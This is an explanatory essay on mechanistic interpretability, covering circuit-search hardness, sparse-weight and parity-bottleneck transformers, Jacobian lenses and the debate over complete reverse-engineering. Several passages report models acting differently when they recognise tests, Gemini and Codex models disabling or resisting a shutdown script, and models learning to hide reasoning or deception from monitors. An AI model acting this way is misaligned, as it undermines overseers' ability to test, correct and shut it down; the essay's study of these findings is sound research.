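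The mixed record of heuristics is consistent with the theorems, but it could also mean simply that the heuristics are crude. Attribution patching makes mistakes even on the three-neuron network, where trying every subset is easy, so computational complexity cannot explain them. A heuristic's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network is hard to search. Proof that a heuristic found a minimum circuit is much stronger evidence that the network was easy to search, at least for that behaviour.

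### A number that stays small

Theorists could settle much of the dispute by proving that circuit search is fixed-parameter tractable when some quantity is small, if experimenters also found that the quantity is small in trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues recommend this approach. Candidates for the quantity include the number of active features, the size of the circuits, redundancy, and the sparsity of the weights.

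If few neurons are active on an input, the search may have fewer neurons to consider. In a network without negative weights, removing neurons can't activate an inactive one, so the search can ignore inactive neurons. With s active neurons, that leaves 2ˢ subsets. If the network has negative weights, the search can't safely ignore inactive neurons, because removing one neuron can activate another. The closest measurement for a large model is an average of up to 300 active features per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, and 300 features have 2³⁰⁰ subsets, far too many to try.

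Small circuits alone do not help enough, since the search is W[1]-hard even when circuit size is a parameter. The circuits may also not be small. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samuel Marks and colleagues needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections for circuits made of SAE features.

Redundancy makes working circuits more common, so a heuristic is more likely to find one, though the circuit it finds may be only one of several competing explanations. How much this helps depends on what share of all subsets work, and no one appears to have measured this share for a large language model.

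Sparse weights alone don't make the search easy, since the friendship network already has them and is still hard to search. With a million people and 100 million friendships, only one in 500,000 of the 10¹⁴ possible connections between the people's neurons and the friendship neurons has a nonzero weight. The search is hard partly because the output neuron receives 100 million connections.

Searching for a circuit becomes feasible if the circuit is small and no neuron receives many connections. Every useful neuron in a circuit must lead to the output, so we can start at the output neuron and work backwards, adding only neurons that feed into the ones already chosen. If each neuron has at most four incoming connections, there are at most about 27 million possible circuits of ten neurons, however large the network is, and a computer could test each of them on a given input.

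Finding a sufficient circuit for one input is therefore fixed-parameter tractable if the parameters are the size of the circuit and the largest number of incoming connections to any neuron. This does not contradict the theorems of Adolfi and colleagues, because their parameters do not include the number of connections per neuron. The result is of little use for ordinary networks, though, because with 2,048 incoming connections per neuron, there could be about 10³² circuits of ten neurons by the same formula.

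### Training with almost every weight at zero

Researchers can try to give a network such a structure during training. Barez and colleagues list several methods for doing this by making features, weights or attention sparse. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained small transformers with sparse weights on Python code. These transformers typically had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which they call channels.

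After every training step, the researchers kept the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They let all the weights be nonzero at first, then gradually lowered the permitted fraction during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also limited activations, so that about one in four was nonzero at each place where parts of the model exchange information.

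To measure whether this made circuits smaller, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For example:

- Should a string end with a single or a double quotation mark?
- Does a list need one closing bracket or two?
- Should `.add` or `+=` follow a variable, depending on whether it holds a set or a string?

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They could remove single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They trained an on–off gate for each of these parts and fixed the removed parts at their average activations. This method is a heuristic, so the circuits may not be the smallest possible. The researchers sometimes removed more parts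 by hand.

The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, which suggests that the rest of the model could not easily do the task without it.

### Nine connections for a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model then outputs the matching mark.

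The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine that the circuit uses. A researcher could plausibly trace the circuit from these connections without knowing the task in advance. By contrast, the six main channels of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections, and the simplified description of that circuit leaves out another 59 components with 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues spent about one working day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

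The researchers used the bracket circuit to predict when the model would fail. The model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and adds a second closing bracket if the average is high enough. A very long nested list should therefore dilute the average and make the model omit the second closing bracket. The full sparse model did make this mistake. It also closed a flat list twice when an earlier comment contained an unmatched opening bracket.

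Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability. This is because chips multiply dense matrices much more efficiently than sparse ones, and because the current training method leaves many neurons dead. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved its performance and made its circuits smaller. But they had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret.

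### A small circuit for a nonsense task

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* measures how small a circuit can be and still do a task, but a circuit can do the task without using the model's own mechanism. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests for this problem with three tasks in ordinary English. It mostly confirms that sparse models have smaller circuits, although on one task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models did.

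The author then invented a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence fragment with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was over 95% accurate. This was larger than the circuit for a sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", which needed about ten. But the model had presumably never learned the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled a new mechanism from the available parts.

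In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Of 100 searches from different random starting points, 77 reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases.

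Some parts also changed their role once the rest of the model was removed. One component detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model. The author set removed activations to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than the averages used by Gao and colleagues, but suspects that averages would have been more faithful. The author criticises the search, not sparse training, but making circuits easier to find is of limited use if the search favours the wrong ones.

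Other researchers have looked at individual weights instead. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated method that uses a language model to test whether people can understand single weights across all the training data. The method doesn't rely on a narrow task like the one that allowed the pronoun circuits to succeed with a shortcut.

### A dictionary that nobody has to find

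*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou et al., 2026) makes features sparse instead of weights. Before each MLP layer, the model converts its activations into a small number of active features from a very large dictionary. The MLP receives only those features, so it cannot use anything outside them. An SAE trained after the fact may miss something that the model uses.

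Storing a large dictionary for every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each direction on demand. Every feature has a binary number. To get one coordinate of the feature's direction, the model counts the 1s in a fixed selection of that number's digits. The coordinate is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd, so its sign depends on the count's parity. All coordinates have the same size.

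With suitably chosen digits, no two directions in the larger model overlap by more than about 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. The model also compares the activations with only some of the features. It scores a first group, keeps the best matches, and then checks only features linked to those.

This removes the need for dictionary learning at these layers, because the directions are known before training starts. Researchers still have to work out what each feature means and how the features combine into circuits.

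They trained models of about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and compared them with dense models trained to nearly the same loss.

| Size | Loss, parity | Loss, dense | Tokens, dense | Extra tokens needed by parity | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.158 | 3.135 | 2.13 billion | 9.4 times as many | 1.5 to 2.1 times as long |
| 1.3 billion | 2.808 | 2.828 | 3.0 billion | 6.7 times as many | 1.2 to 1.6 times as long |

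Mack and colleagues estimate that the larger model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar ability. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the estimate for sparse weights.

The parity features were slightly better than SAEs trained on the dense models at identifying known categories of text, scoring 0.802 against 0.786 for the better SAE. They did worse on the automated interpretability test, scoring 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891, but that test is not very informative, since partly random SAEs also do well on it. More relevantly, on three tasks with known circuits, changing the model's answers took fewer edits with parity features than with SAE features.

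The bottleneck covers only the MLP layers. Placing it before attention gave a similar loss but made the features harder to interpret. The advantage over SAEs was smallest in completing a sentence with the right name, a task that depends mostly on attention.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Nearly all the models that people use are dense, so it matters whether a circuit found in a sparse model also exists in a dense one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the sparse bracket model's circuit that long lists would lead it to make a mistake, and the same lists also led dense models of similar ability to make it. This is some evidence that dense models count brackets in a similar way. Sparse and dense models also predict largely the same tokens well or poorly, but two models can do that with different mechanisms.

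For a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a four-layer dense model. At each layer, a "bridge" translates one model's activations into the other's. Training rewards translations that let a computation start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same output as the dense model.

They then took a channel in a sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of Python should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

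These experiments show that a sparse model can help researchers find directions that control a dense model, but not that the dense model has the same small circuit. The researchers chose both channels by hand, and training had pushed the sparse models to match the dense one. When they searched dense models directly, the circuits they found were about 16 times larger.

Dense models also lack the sparsity that would make the search tractable, since their neurons have many incoming connections. Describing these models in terms of features may not solve this, because even a perfect set of features would be connected by interference weights, according to an Anthropic article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. If researchers could identify these weights accurately, they might be able to remove them and recover a sparse model, but the known reliable tests are impractical for a whole large model.

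## Is complete reverse-engineering still worth attempting?

Nobody can fully reverse-engineer a large language model today, and researchers disagree about whether to keep trying. Between 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from that goal. Some researchers argue that it is still worth pursuing, and others that it was a mistake from the start.

### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of text

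Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott defend the last of these views in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been much smaller. Summaries also tend to leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

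Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affect a network's output, but a 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models the way meteorologists study weather, starting with large patterns instead of single molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

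The argument that a complete explanation would be too long to understand is sound if one person has to grasp all of it at once. Adler and Shavit's counting argument supports it, since almost any list of a million ANDs needs an explanation of at least 18.5 million bits. But a complete explanation could work like an encyclopaedia, which is useful even though nobody memorises it. Programmers maintain software with millions of lines by reading the parts relevant to the problem at hand.

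The claim that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. The Stanford blog post *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases where interpretability improved AI systems. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier than any previous one. But these successes came from partial understanding, so they are not evidence that complete understanding is possible.

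Hendrycks and Hiscott add that nobody has shown that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could follow. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite hypothesis, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand, but neither side has proved its position.

### Two laboratories change course

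In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been disappointed by the progress towards complete reverse-engineering, its own included, and named several obstacles:

- Features overlap, including across layers.
- Dictionary learning leaves errors that show no sign of going away.
- Models repair themselves. When a researcher removes one component, others may compensate, which makes the result of the experiment hard to interpret.
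- Models now write long chains of reasoning, choose words partly at random and call other programs, so explaining one pass through the network covers only a small part of what they do.
- Models designed to be interpretable are still too expensive to compete with the most capable ones.

The team thinks networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the most important parts of their behaviour, and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". Interpretability has succeeded mostly with the clear structure. The team is willing to ignore the heuristics or put limits on their effects, and accepts that this leaves its understanding incomplete.

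It now prefers to start with a problem where it can measure success. Its main example is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in activation space associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

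The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and SAEs did no better than this method, which is much simpler. But the result may be confounded, because the direction might also contain something that affects misbehaviour directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions this possibility but calls it unlikely in this case.

DeepMind's team investigated another case without needing to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

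A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is working better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

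Part of the reason is urgency. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The two teams base their decisions on slow progress, persistent errors and pressing safety problems, all of which could change, and not on a hardness theorem. DeepMind's team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is giving up. It says that it cannot rule out success with more time, and describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

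### The case for deeper understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, replied within days with a personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives only a little information, and the picture can be misleading. Complete understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once.

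Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on the next system. If they know only that it has worked so far, they may get no warning before it fails.

The explanation for Gemini in the shutdown experiment did not carry over to some of OpenAI's Codex models. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that these models still occasionally resisted shutdown when the prompt gave shutdown priority. This doesn't prove that a deeper explanation would have carried over. The best evidence for Gao's view is still limited. It is that the bracket-counting circuit in a sparse transformer correctly predicted a mistake that dense models also make.

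Critics of the ambitious programme worry that it has no good way to measure progress. Gao replies that it has demanding tests, and that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest of them. In one kind of test, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to predict the activations, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanations are complete, the model should perform as well as before.

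As evidence of progress, Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares two circuits for behaviours of similar complexity. The circuit researchers found in 2022 for completing a sentence with the right name had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Circuits in weight-sparse transformers can have about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the sparse models were trained to be interpretable. Gao hopes to build an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and use what it teaches to build an interpretable GPT-2, but accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

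The pragmatic approach could also make such understanding less likely. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives may not be the work that produces the most understanding. In the discussion of DeepMind's post, one commenter makes a similar point, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories.

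DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. Its main example supports both sides, because Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and only later had a result they could measure.

### Finding one problem or ruling out all of them

Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on the question. To show that Sonnet 4.5 behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers need only one intervention that reveals the difference, and they don't have to know what the rest of the network does. A partial explanation is also enough for finding a hidden goal or the cause of a particular mistake, because other researchers can check the finding directly.

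Showing that a model has no hidden goal is different, because the evidence has to cover everything the model might do. For example, someone who knew only A and C in the three-neuron network would not know to expect the mistake on the fourth input.

One commenter on Gao's post uses this point to argue against the ambitious programme. Nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, but perhaps they could look up the relevant part for each question. To be certain of the answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter thinks this is unattainable and that anyone who settles for less certainty is no longer being ambitious.

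This is a fair objection to aiming for certainty, but current methods could improve a lot without reaching it. An explanation that covered 99% of a model's computation would leave less room for undetected problems than one that covered 65%. It would not justify 99% confidence that the model is safe, though, because a dangerous behaviour could depend entirely on the unexplained 1%.

Partial methods are also weaker when developers train a model to satisfy them. Suppose a monitor looks for one direction associated with deception, and training penalises the model whenever the monitor detects it. The model may become less deceptive, or it may learn to represent deception differently. Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks deeper understanding would be more robust to this, because it would let developers find and correct the cause.

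### Reading words from the middle of a model

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is a partial method that translates a middle layer's activations into words the model may be likely to use later. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each measuring how much one number in the model's later activations would change if one number in the middle layer changed slightly.

The method has three steps:

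1. Calculate the Jacobian at many positions in many texts.
2. Average these tables to get one table for the layer.
3. For a new text, multiply the layer's activations by the average table, and convert the result into scores for words in the same way that the model converts its final activations.

A high score for "Paris", for example, means that the activations contain something that would typically make the model more likely to output "Paris", even if it is not about to do so.

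This requires no dictionary learning, because the model's vocabulary provides the labels and the slopes provide a direction for each one. In a layer of 2,304 neurons, the average table has about 5.3 million entries, compared with about 340 million weights in an SAE with 73,728 features. Calculating the slopes still takes many backward passes, but researchers only have to do it once per layer. The method may also miss concepts that have no suitable word in the vocabulary.

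The three-neuron network shows both why the method can work and where it fails. Its output is C = ReLU(A − 2B). On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output's slope is 1 with respect to A and −2 with respect to B. On the other two inputs, the output neuron's total is zero, so both slopes are zero by convention. The average slopes over the four inputs are 0.5 and −1, so the lens calculates 0.5A − B. If we apply the method to the inputs instead of the hidden layer, both average slopes are 0.5, and the lens calculates 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

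| x₁ | x₂ | Network's output | Lens on the hidden layer | Lens on the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When applied to the hidden layer, the lens gives exactly half the correct output for every input, so it ranks the inputs correctly. When applied to the inputs themselves, it gives its highest score to (1, 1), where the real output is 0. The network hasn't yet calculated whether both inputs are on, and no linear map can calculate this. A lens can therefore mislead if the later layers still have important nonlinear computation to do.

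Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that averaging causes its own problems, because very noisy slopes at some positions in a text corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard the groups that give poor results. The new lens revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still uses one linear map per layer.

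Anthropic describes the original study as revealing a workspace in Claude that holds information absent from the model's output. That information is valuable to someone monitoring the model. But a lens only lists what the activations appear to represent. It does not show how the model computed those representations, and researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses them. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction when they grade claims about features, from claims that a feature is present in the activations to claims that it explains the network's computation.

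### An explanation that no person reads

The argument about terabytes and paragraphs does not apply if the reader is a machine. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, sets out how the Alignment Research Center hopes to use such explanations:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Turn this structure into advice for an estimator, a program that predicts the model's behaviour from its weights.
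3. Use the estimator to calculate, for example, the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to reduce this probability.

Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion. Testers would need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An estimator could in principle calculate the risk without any observed failures. It could use advice, meaning extra information supplied about the model, that is as long as the model and that nobody has to understand.

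Length still matters, since the weights are already a complete description that a machine can read, and an explanation is useful only if it saves work compared with running the model. The Center has not yet found such an explanation for its trained 432-parameter model. The goal is easier to define without a human reader, but the computational difficulty remains.

### What AI agents can speed up

AI agents might help people find a complete explanation even if people cannot read all of it, and some of the recent evidence is encouraging. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They then gave this tool to agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from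 start to finish.

Agents with the tool did better than those using baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. The second result matters because researchers looking for a hidden goal in an earlier experiment had access to the training documents, and DeepMind's team points out that some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

The descriptions are not always trustworthy. The describing model is trained to write descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true or easy to understand. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this model can invent thoughts that the original model did not have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. The agents' task was also to find a problem that someone had put into the model, so the kind of answer was known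 in advance. Success at this does not show that agents could certify an ordinary model as safe.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. It argues that most neurons make sense without any dictionary, so researchers can study networks directly and use agents to test explanations at scale. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, about 90% of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activations were counted separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable.

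On this view, much of what looks like superposition is a neuron expanding from one concept to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two. If the hypothesis is right, finding the units of explanation will be much easier than many researchers feared. Finding the smallest circuit could still be hard, as it is in the friendship network, where every neuron has a simple meaning but the search is NP-hard.

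Agents could make it practical to examine every neuron. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its MLP layers. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 137 working years, but thousands of agents could divide the work.

But testing more hypotheses also produces more false discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. If agents tested one false hypothesis about each of 1.6 million neurons, with a 5% false positive rate, about 80,000 false hypotheses would pass.

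Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, SAEs and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. Agents could also do these checks easily, for instance by repeating every analysis on an untrained network.

Cheaper labour helps much less when neurons have to be tested in combination. Suppose agents could run a million tests per second on Qwen3-32B. They could remove each neuron individually in two seconds and every pair in about 16 days, but testing all groups of three would take 23,000 years. A millionfold increase in speed would cut this to about eight days, but testing all groups of five would still take about three billion years. If the search covers all subsets, a millionfold increase lets agents search only 20 more neurons in the same time,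 because each added neuron doubles the number of subsets and 2²⁰ is about a million.

Agents would do better to avoid most of these tests. They could use what they learn about trained networks to choose promising combinations, or look for a property that makes the search fixed-parameter tractable. Unless P equals NP, no method for these searches is fast on every network, so the agents would have to exploit a property of real networks that the hardest cases lack.
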